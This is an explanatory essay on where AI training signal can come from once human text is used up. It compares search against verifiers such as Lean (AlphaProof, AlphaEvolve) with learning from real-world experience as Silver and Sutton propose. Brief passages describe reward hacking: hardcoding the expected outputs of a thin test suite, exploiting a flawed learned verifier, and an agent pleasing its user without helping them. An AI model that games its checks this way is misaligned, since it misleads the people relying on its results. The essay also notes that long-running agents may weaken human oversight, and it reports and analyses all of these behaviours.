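# Searching against a verifier or learning from the world: two routes to further AI progress after human data

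## Where new training signal can come from once human text is used up

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers have built these models mainly from text people wrote, such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. Each generation has needed far more text than the one before, and the supply is finite, so AI researchers have debated for several years what models could learn from next. A model could make many attempts at a problem and learn from those that pass an automatic check. It could also act in the world, or watch it, and learn from what happens. Some researchers think it is too early to worry about running out of text, since developers have yet to get the most out of what they already have.

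The choice of training signal affects how fast AI can improve. More chips speed up proof-checking, but a field trial of wheat still takes a growing season.

### How a model learns

Training starts with *pretraining*. Developers cut a very large body of text into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word, and have the model predict every token from the ones before it. Given "The capital of France is", a model early in training spreads its guesses over thousands of tokens. Each time the text continues with "Paris", the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "Paris" gets a higher probability next time. The usual measure of progress is the pretraining loss, or *log-perplexity*, which averages the model's error over N tokens of text it has not seen:

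loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a lower loss, about 0.69.

Training on text needs no human labeling, because the text supplies its own right answers, but it takes a lot of data. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the perhaps 200 million that a keen reader has taken in by the age of 20, according to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024). A large enough gain in *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, would make the shortage of text much less pressing.

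*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. A chess program, for example, gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training makes the moves from its won games more likely. For a language model, one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or action, is called a *rollout*. The reward can come from a *verifier*, an automatic check that accepts or rejects the answer. One example is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. If a model makes 100 rollouts at a theorem and Lean accepts seven, the *pass rate* is 7%, and training makes the kind of reasoning in those seven more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

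Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning inside Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the competition. Together, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached a silver medallist's score after several days of computing.

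If a verifier checks too little, a model can pass it without doing what the task was meant to require. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, if the tests for a programming task cover only three inputs, a model can get full marks with a program that stores the three expected outputs.

### How much text there is

The forecast people usually quote comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses the size of Google's index as a proxy for the searchable web. The 2024 revision estimates that the index holds about 250 billion pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Accounting for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the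 free archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion. For the whole web, including the parts search engines cannot reach, the median estimate is 3,100 trillion.

Much of that text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model much. But they also estimated that training on the same text several times could multiply the stock's effective size by three to five. Epoch AI's summary, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the stock after both adjustments at around 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three.

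Demand was growing fast enough to use up that stock. The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had historically grown 2.4-fold each year. Four more years at that rate gives about 330 trillion. Epoch therefore forecast that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year sooner if they trained models on more text than is strictly efficient to make them cheaper to run. The date is uncertain, and in 2022 Epoch had forecast 2024.

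A second count, published on the blog Educating Silicon in May 2024, estimated the text available from each source. All distinct books come to about 21 trillion tokens, all academic articles to one trillion, and public code to less than that. The estimated upper limit for usable public text was 100 to 200 trillion tokens. Epoch's figure of 300 trillion is higher, but it includes the bonus for repetition. Before that bonus, 10% to 40% of 510 trillion is 51 to 204 trillion, so the two counts roughly agree.

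Private text might include 1,200 trillion tokens of stored email and 650 trillion of stored instant messages, but the same author considers both off limits to any responsible company. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing full time for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

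Epoch's range is still in circulation in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats it, as do newspapers including China's *Science and Technology Daily*, where 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, describes good training data as the industry's hard currency. The forecast has become harder to check because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets for their most resource-intensive models. Thinking Machines Lab released an open model in July 2026 that it had trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, as Willison (2026) noted. That is near the roughly 58 trillion that Epoch's trend implies for 2026, but a young company's first open release is weak evidence about the biggest laboratories. Epoch AI has also published a faster growth rate, 3.7-fold a year, which would bring the crossing point forward to about 2027.

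The web is still growing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl adds three to five billion pages a month. But people write a shrinking share of new content. AI had generated just over half of newly published online content by early 2025, according to an analysis cited by Stanford HAI. The shortage of human text is also worse in some languages than in others. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*.

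OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI had exhausted all human data, as well as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's talk of "peak data". The objection has some merit on quantity, because so much text is privately held. It is weaker against Epoch's claim, which is about public text.

Models could supply some of the new training text themselves. By one report, OpenAI's systems were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. But a model trained repeatedly on raw model output tends to become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing this *synthetic data* with human text avoids the worst of the problem and can speed up training, though Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a lack of real data in pretraining. Synthetic data has worked better in areas such as mathematics, programming and games, where there is a way to sort good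 output from bad.

### Two places to look

Educating Silicon's unsigned essay *Where is the world rich in feedback?* (17 December 2024) builds a general account on that observation. It appeared shortly after Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that we have only one internet. According to the essay, once developers have used up human data, new information can come from "search against a verifier, which trades compute for information", or from observing and interacting with the world.

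*Search* here means generating many candidate answers or steps and keeping those that score well under a verifier. It trades compute for information in the sense that a model can make thousands of failed attempts at a proof, use the verifier to pick out the one that works, and then train on it in the next round. The proof is new to the model, although in one sense it adds no information, because the theorem already followed from its axioms.

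If nobody has measured anything that settles whether a compound damages the liver, no number of attempts at an answer will reveal it. Someone has to collect new data. One way is *observation*, which means recording what happens without intervening, as a weather station does. Another is *interaction*, which means taking an action in an environment outside the model and learning from the result, as a chemist does when mixing two reagents to see what forms.

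Reinforcement learning needs a reward and synthetic data needs a filter, and the author treats these as nearly the same requirement. AI should therefore improve fastest where feedback is quick and cheap, and the essay goes through the main domains with that in mind.

The first source of new training signal is games. A *simulator* is a program that imitates part of the world so that an agent can practise in it, and the rules of chess make a perfect one because a program that follows them is playing real chess. A match takes very little computing to run, lasts about 40 moves and usually shows which player was better. A program that plays against itself also always has an opponent of the right strength. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go and chess this way without seeing any human games. But self-play alone has not been enough in some other games. DeepMind's StarCraft system needed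 human matches to get started. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, programs that had practised only against themselves did badly in games with several people because they had never learned human conventions.

Mathematics and code are the next source of training signal. Lean, a compiler or a test suite can check an answer without a person, so the supply of signal is limited only by compute. However, the result is only a pass or a fail, and a fail doesn't show what to change.

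Online behaviour, such as clicks on adverts, purchases and time spent on a site, is another source. The author plots it in the same fast, cheap corner as games, and companies like Google and TikTok have tuned their systems on it for years. Unlike mathematics, it depends on people visiting a site and responding. A purchase is also a good example of a *grounded reward*, which comes from measuring the consequences of an action rather than asking an expert beforehand whether the advert looks promising.

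In the physical world, by contrast, data costs more and results take longer to arrive. The author expected new companies to form around control of one stream of such data, much as Tesla has its driving records. This has since happened in robotics. 姚 describes Mecka AI, a start-up that recruits ordinary people to wear motion sensors while they make coffee or repair appliances, then sells the recordings to makers of humanoid robots. Investors valued it at $500 million after two years.

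Writing is hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model when the essay appeared, had improved greatly at mathematics and code but hardly at all at prose, because no checker can determine which of two essays is correct. The essay suggests having one model judge another's work, because recognising a good book is easier than writing one. This might go "reasonably far" before the judge's preferences diverge from people's.

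Easily obtained feedback does not guarantee success. The computer game NetHack offers such feedback along with the other advantages of a game, but language-model agents scored close to zero on it at the time.

### Computing an answer or going to look

Educating Silicon classes training with a proof checker as search, but David Silver and Richard Sutton, both leading figures in reinforcement learning, count it as experience. Their *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) contrasts an era of human data with a coming one in which agents learn mostly from their own experience. Their argument builds on AlphaProof, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. The AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, has Silver among its authors and credits the result to "grounded experience".

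I don't think either side has made a mistake.

Silver and Sutton classify training data by whether a person or the agent produced it. Educating Silicon classifies it by where the information came from. The second method is more useful for judging how fast AI can improve, because an agent that practises in Lean is limited only by computing speed, while one that tests treatments has to wait to see how patients respond.

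The two routes differ in whether someone could, in principle, compute the answer from what people already know. If so, generating candidates and checking them is search. If someone has to look, the route is observation or interaction. By this test AlphaProof is search, however its makers describe it. Educating Silicon even allows that a system could start from axioms and, with enough computation, reinvent all of mathematics without reference to the outside world; the same system could never work out how deep a particular lake is.

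A physicist might say that known laws already determine how a drug binds to a protein, so a big enough computer could in principle replace laboratory experiments. Whether any affordable computer can do so is an empirical question.

Some activities can belong to either route, depending on how they are set up. Running code is search if the program runs in isolation, even though the model acts and gets a result, because the source code, the inputs and the rules of the language fix the output, and someone with enough patience could work it out on paper. If the program queries a live website, or its score depends on what customers do with it, the result has to be observed, so running it is learning from the world. Machine-learning experiments are harder to classify because they are programs, but nobody knows how to get their results except by running them.

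Practice in a hand-built simulator is also search. Engineers build the simulator from what they already know about things such as friction and joints, and a robot that trains in it can discover only the consequences of that knowledge. Those consequences may be surprising and valuable, but engineers still have to test the robot on a real floor to find out whether that floor behaves like the simulated one. The essay makes a similar point about medicine: a very good simulation of biology would probably not replace clinical trials, but far fewer of them might fail.

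A *world model* is a simulator that the agent has learned from data. Under the test, collecting that data counts as observation or interaction, while practising inside the finished model counts as search, because everything the agent meets there follows from recordings it already has. An agent can get many hours of practice from one hour of recording this way, which is why Educating Silicon treats learned simulators as a form of better sample efficiency. But if the recordings never showed ice, no amount of practice in the model will teach the agent how real ice behaves, and it has to collect new data from the world.

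## The case for searching against a verifier

Search can only find what already follows from the rules a system starts with. The case for it is that people have worked out few of those consequences so far, and computation is getting cheaper.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers like to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and someone with a simpler method and far more computing power overtakes them. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

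Sutton's essay supports spending a lot of computation on search, but he doesn't think search is enough. He later wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Silver, and has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake".

The argument about verifiers comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a while to solve and almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that whatever is "possible to solve and easy to verify will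 be solved by AI". He gives five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from worse to better, as well as pass or fail them.

When a task has these properties, a neural network can take many training steps and learn a lot from each. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

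Wei's evidence is that nearly every popular AI benchmark of the past decade has the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that is hard to score is unlikely to become popular, so the record contains very few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. His reasoning about training steps is more convincing.

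Some tasks fail Wei's test. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Inventing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. However, people can often make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests does the same for a program. How many tasks are easy to check therefore depends partly on how much effort people put into building checks.

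Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly argues, in a passage that Willison quotes, that verifiability is the feature that best predicts whether this kind of training can automate a task. An AI can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient and "rewardable", meaning that the AI can start again, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. Wei's list doesn't include resetting, which rules out many tasks. Proving a theorem meets this requirement, but treating a patient doesn't, because a doctor can't return the patient to an earlier state and try another drug.

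Forecasts should also account for what the laboratories decide to put into training. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes Karpathy as saying that "if you're in the circuits that were part of the RL, you fly", and that outside them you struggle. A task can be checkable and still see little progress because nobody has built a training environment for it.

### From a lucky attempt to a stronger model

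The basic method is a loop:

1. The model makes many attempts at each of a large set of problems.
2. A verifier checks every attempt.
3. The developers keep the successes.
4. They train the model on those successes, which makes similar attempts more likely.
5. The improved model goes back to the problems, including ones that it failed before.

The loop can start with a model that nearly always fails. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is then

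P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 3,000 attempts it is about 95%. So a model that almost always fails can still be useful, provided that a verifier can pick out the correct answer.

Training makes the gains compound. Suppose the model solves a harder problem only once in a million attempts. A thousand attempts would then have a 0.1% chance of solving it. But if training on easier problems raises the pass rate to one in a thousand, the same thousand attempts would have a 63% chance. Any successes then become training data for even harder problems.

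The formula is optimistic for two reasons. First, attempts by one model are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on a given problem. Second, an average pass rate can mislead. A model might score 1% on a set of problems because it solves each one once in 100 tries, or because it always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the rest. In the second case, extra attempts add nothing. If p is exactly zero, the loop can't start, because there are no correct attempts for the verifier to select.

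Developers can spend computation on search at two times. *Search while answering* makes many attempts at the current problem and returns one that passes the verifier, but leaves the model no better at the next problem. *Search while training* uses the attempts to change the model itself, so the search runs once and every later answer benefits. The best-known systems combine the two in different proportions.

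### Finding enough problems to practise on

AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, was an early success for the whole loop. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each move in training, the program explored 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly. The moves it explored most were usually better than the network's first guess. Training then pushed the network towards the search's choices and towards the actual result by reducing

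loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and the last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started the network from random play. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on about 5,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs). After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

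Besides cheap simulation and clear results, board games had other features that made this possible:

- All of chess unfolds from one starting position, so the program could create its own practice material just by playing.
- The choice at each turn was limited. The researchers could describe every possible chess move with a fixed list of 4,672.
- The board is a grid, and the researchers gave the network a matching structure.

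Lean checks mathematical proofs as reliably as the rules of a board game determine the winner, but mathematics has no single starting position or fixed list of moves. AlphaProof is largely an attempt to make up for the lack of both.

A theorem prover can't generate its own practice material by playing from a standard opening, so it needs a supply of statements to prove, and people had written relatively few of these in Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes how DeepMind trained a version of the language model Gemini to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, starting with about 2,500 that experts translated by hand. The model then turned roughly a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem. This took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one chip running for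 a day).

Many of the translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was correct 60% of the time. These errors hardly matter for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check the result either way. Search produced nearly all the new proofs, working from questions that people had supplied.

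Lean proofs are built from *tactics*, short commands that change what is left to prove. For example, a tactic can split the goal "A and B" into two goals, A and B. AlphaProof's network generates several possible tactics from the current goals and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean runs the tactics and checks which ones are valid. The search then spends most of its time on the promising branches. Where a goal has split in two, it concentrates on the part that looks harder, because both parts must be proved. Each tactic reduces the reward by one point, which encourages short proofs.

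AlphaZero had started from random play, but AlphaProof's team first pretrained its network on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. In the main loop that followed, a scheduling program handed out statements and chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. The program favoured statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed a longer search after each failure. The team threw away failed attempts and trained the network on the successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with a small share of the human-written proofs.

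This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days and shows how much search during training can improve a system. The finished system solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search on each. Earlier versions could not match that even with far more search. According to Google DeepMind (2024), each verified proof makes the model better at solving harder problems.

AlphaProof is still mixed evidence that search can take over from human data. It first learned mathematics from human text, and people wrote the million problems. Search multiplied what the team could get out of that material, perhaps enormously, but AlphaProof did not have to choose what was worth proving. The team say that research mathematics will also require new concepts, and that giving a system a sense of which ideas are interesting remains an open problem.

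### Working harder on one problem

AlphaProof can also keep searching after its main training. The team tested it on 258 past non-geometry Olympiad problems and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. The table combines the test results with the breakdown by subject in the supplement to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

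| Average computation per problem | All Olympiad problems | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

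From the first row to the last, computation rises 360,000-fold and the Olympiad score rises by 25 percentage points. Each doubling of computation adds between 1.2 and 1.5 points. Supporters of search can rightly point out that the gains continue over the whole range, and sceptics that each one takes twice as much computation as the last. It therefore matters a great deal whether training can reduce the computation needed.

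The "extra training" in the last two rows is *test-time reinforcement learning*. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of a hard problem, including special cases, generalisations and facts that might help prove it. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem. It solves the easier variants first and specialises in this one problem, so that it may eventually prove the original. This method has features of both kinds of search, because the network learns, but does so to answer a single question.

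AlphaProof used this method at the 2024 Olympiad. Experts first translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and one translation took more than a day. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini guessed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each guess. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to the hardest. The three proofs it then found took two to three days each, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave them full marks. Only five human contestants solved the hardest of the three problems.

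The companion system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, and the table shows the same weakness. Poor practice material may be one cause, because the translator succeeded on 81% of the algebra problems in its test but only 33% of the combinatorics problems. Combinatorics may also be harder to do in Lean. Better translation would help if the practice material is the cause, but it might not if the cause is the difficulty of working in Lean.

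AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, searches for programs instead of proofs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop that imitates natural selection. The user supplies a first program, which is usually poor, and an *evaluator*, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. A language model rewrites parts of the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the selection also preserves some variety, for example in the length of the programs. This is search while answering, because the language model itself doesn't change as the programs improve.

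A score gives the search more information than a pass or a fail. For example, AlphaEvolve has worked on finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. A program that packs them a little more tightly gets a slightly better score, and the next round can build on it. Wei thinks this problem fits his five properties perfectly. A standard worry in machine learning is that a system may do well on its training problems and badly on new ones. Wei points out that this doesn't matter for AlphaEvolve, because solving a single problem is enough if that problem is unsolved and valuable.

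AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that needs only 49. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found one with 48, for complex numbers. Programmers can break large matrices into 4×4 blocks repeatedly, so the saving applies at every level. The white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, lists improvements to 14 matrix multiplication algorithms. It is impressive that a general-purpose system went further than an earlier DeepMind system built specifically to search for such algorithms.

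Someone still has to build the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing early results. A search may run unaided once the goal is in code, but putting the goal into code can be the slow part.

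### Is the verifier doing the work?

All these systems use enormous amounts of computation, so their success may be due to the computation rather than the verifier. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing two ways of teaching a language model to make good use of a longer answer. In the *verifier-free* method, the model learns to copy n correct worked solutions. In the *verifier-based* method, it makes n attempts, gets a score for each, and learns or searches for higher scores. The model earns a point for each token left in its budget once it has found the answer, so the score rewards speed as well as accuracy.

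They proved that the gap between the two methods can grow with the token budget, H. The copying model may fall short of the best model that training could reasonably reach by an amount that grows like H/√n, where n is the size of the training set. The verifier-based model's shortfall grows no faster than about H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, these are 100 and 1, ignoring constant factors. When H and n grow together, the first shortfall keeps rising with the square root of H, while the second stays roughly flat.

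Some correct solutions go straight to the answer, while others reach it only after several mistakes. A model that copies them all learns the mistakes along with the good ideas. A model can instead use scores to choose which of its own attempts to imitate.

The proof assumes that the original model's attempts vary considerably in quality and that the model has a reasonable chance of doing clearly better than its own average. Setlur and colleagues found that both conditions held for the Llama models they examined. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, they had a model produce several answers and trained a second model to choose the best. To reach the same accuracy, the copying method needed about eight times as much computation while answering and more than six times as much training data.

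Copying did better than the verifier-based method by 2.1 percentage points on problems where the model's solutions varied little, but worse by 4.7 points where they varied most. Pretrained models' solutions usually vary a lot, so the verifier-based method did better on average.

Setlur and colleagues count the loop described earlier as verifier-free if developers use the verifier only to filter the model's attempts and then train the model to copy the ones that pass. Their result therefore supports using the verifier's scores more fully, either in training or to choose between answers, but it doesn't support this simplest version of the loop. AlphaProof falls somewhere in between. Its network learns tactics by copying successful proofs, but it also learns to estimate how far it is from a proof, and Lean checks its work while it searches.

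The verifiers in these experiments were also mostly trained models, which make mistakes. In a simplified test with large token budgets, the verifier became less accurate, and the model seems to have begun exploiting the verifier's errors. A proof checker such as Lean is much harder to exploit, so the comparison may understate what search can do in mathematics.

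## The case for learning from the world

A proof checker works because mathematicians agreed on the rules of proof before anyone built it. Nobody has a complete set of rules for deciding whether a drug is safe or whether a lesson will help a particular child, so someone has to try the drug or the lesson and observe the result. Silver and Sutton expect AI agents to do much of this testing, and think the resulting data will eventually be far larger than everything people have written.

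They begin their April 2025 essay with the shortage of text and add that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing". They don't measure the slowdown, but their case doesn't depend on it, because more text would still contain only what people already know.

Artificial data doesn't solve this if the procedure for making it stays the same, because an improving agent soon outgrows it. If a program generates school algebra problems, a weak model learns a lot from them at first, but once it can solve them all, every attempt earns the same reward and it stops learning. An agent that learns from its own activity keeps getting new material, because as it improves it reaches situations it couldn't reach before. Supporters of search can accept this argument, since AlphaProof's training also moved on to harder problems as the system improved.

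Silver and Sutton also object to human raters. Developers often train chat models by asking people which answers they prefer and rewarding the model for those. A rater who judges an answer before seeing its results won't reward a strategy that looks wrong but works, so the agent can't get far beyond the rater. The famous example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that the experts commenting on the second game were sure AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to winning. AlphaGo could learn to value such moves because the rules of Go determine who has won, so the example supports verifiers over human raters.

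Silver and Sutton's argument about inherited errors does count against verifiers. An agent trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas. Without that contact with reality, they write, even a sophisticated agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

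A verifier can't catch an error that its designers share. In 1800, a program for checking predictions about the planets would have used Newton's laws. Mercury's orbit departs very slightly from those laws, so the program would have rejected the correct prediction. Astronomers discovered the departure by measuring Mercury's position. The argument is strong in medicine, where an accepted theory may be false, but weak in mathematics, where a theorem only has to follow from its axioms.

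### How an agent would learn from experience

Most chatbots in 2025 carried little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from one long *stream* of experience, as animals do. An AI language tutor could follow the same learner for years, notice gaps and change its teaching methods. A long stream also lets an agent learn that an action's benefits can come much later. Making a nervous learner speak might lower their marks this month but raise them next year, and an agent that sees only one lesson can't find that out.

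They also want agents to have richer actions and observations. A chatbot exchanges text with a person. An agent could use a computer through the same screen as a person, run its own code, or operate a telescope remotely. A model trained on an archive of images is limited to what astronomers decided to photograph, while an agent that controls the telescope can point it wherever its current theory seems most likely to fail.

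Their third proposal is grounded rewards. People can still supply these rewards, as long as they report what happened to them. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake. Silver and Sutton compare such an agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are a large part of that experience. They list dozens of other possible reward signals, including exam results, profits, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels.

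The last proposal concerns planning. Current models reason mostly in human language, and Silver and Sutton doubt that this is the most efficient way to think. They expect agents to discover other ways, and to check their plans against a world model. Suppose a health assistant is deciding whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. Its world model predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would change after each, and the assistant recommends whichever has the better forecast. If it recommends the gym and the user never goes, it corrects the model.

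DeepMind's MuZero already learns a model of each game it plays and uses that model to plan. Kahn describes the system as mastering many games without being told the rules. Sutton nevertheless claimed, in Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that the field has no examples of learning a model and then planning with it. His co-founder Khurram Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models with "self-discovered abstractions", which is easier to defend. Someone planning a trip, for example, thinks about catching a flight, not about every muscle movement on the way to the airport. Sutton and Javed want an agent to find useful abstractions like this for itself.

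### Letting users steer the reward

An agent that maximised a single signal, such as its user's step count, would make a poor assistant. Silver and Sutton sketch a way for people to choose the goal:

1. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, selects relevant signals and combines them into one number, the reward.
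3. The agent learns to raise that number.
4. The user sometimes reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network to fit.

A very simple version of the reward might be

reward = a × steps walked + b × hours slept − c × resting heart rate

Learning then happens at two levels. The agent changes its behaviour to raise the reward, and a slower process changes a, b and c to raise the user's satisfaction. If the agent keeps sending its user on midnight walks, the step count goes up, sleep goes down and the user complains. The slower process then increases b. In this way, a few complaints can direct a lot of learning that needs no human labels.

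This scheme puts human judgement back at the top level, but people now judge actions after seeing their consequences. That is an improvement when people can feel the consequences, as they can with tiredness, but it helps much less when harm takes years to appear. An agent could also learn to please its user without doing them any good, which would be reward hacking at the upper level. Silver and Sutton think that trial and error can often correct a bad reward function gradually, but they offer no guarantee. They also accept that people will have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to understand.

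### A world bigger than any model of it

Sutton and Javed also want agents that never stop learning because of what they call the *big world hypothesis*. Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarised an early version from a talk by Javed. In this version, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, so the agent can't represent the best *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, even with infinite data.

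More data doesn't remove this limit, because it comes from the size of the agent. For example, suppose a weather forecaster can store only one number, which it uses as its forecast for the next day, in a city where winter days are about 0°C and summer days about 20°C. If the number has to stay fixed, the best choice is 10, which is wrong by about ten degrees in both seasons. If the forecaster replaces the number each evening with that day's temperature, it will usually be wrong by only a few degrees. A larger forecaster could store a typical temperature for each day of the year and wouldn't need to keep updating to follow the seasons. Sutton and Javed think every agent is like the small forecaster, too small to store all it would need to know about the world.

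Their main evidence is that the world contains other agents. Two equally complex minds can't each hold a complete model of the other, however large both become. Javed also gave Sequoia a human example. Some people lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, and at first can't walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, as their brains replace something that had been true for 20 years.

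A language model in use doesn't change in this way, because its developers freeze its *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Sonya Huang, who interviewed the pair for Sequoia, pointed out that chatbots remember things about their users and learn from the conversation. Javed replied that this changes the information the model works with but not the model itself. He accepts that the coding tool Cursor practises a form of continual learning, since it updates its autocomplete model from the pooled behaviour of its users. But he would like to teach his own copy something specific, even if 100,000 other users behave differently.

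The hypothesis is hard to dispute, but it implies only that any agent's knowledge will be approximate, not how quickly that knowledge will become outdated. A model of French grammar stays useful for decades, while a model of share prices may be out of date within the hour. The hypothesis therefore matters less in practice for tasks in slow-changing subjects, where frozen models can do a great deal of valuable work.

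### Who builds the practice world

Sutton and Javed's dislike of synthetic data follows from the same idea. Javed asked who decides which synthetic data is good, since anyone can write a program whose output would make a model worse. Huang suggested that developers can decide through training, by keeping whatever data reduces the model's error. Javed answered that somebody still has to produce the data, and asked who would do so if every engineer at the big laboratories went on holiday.

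His example is a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. A company would first have to hire experts to work out what the right synthetic data should look like, and simulating 50 different universes wouldn't help until they had. A drone that flew around and listened to its own echoes could learn without the experts.

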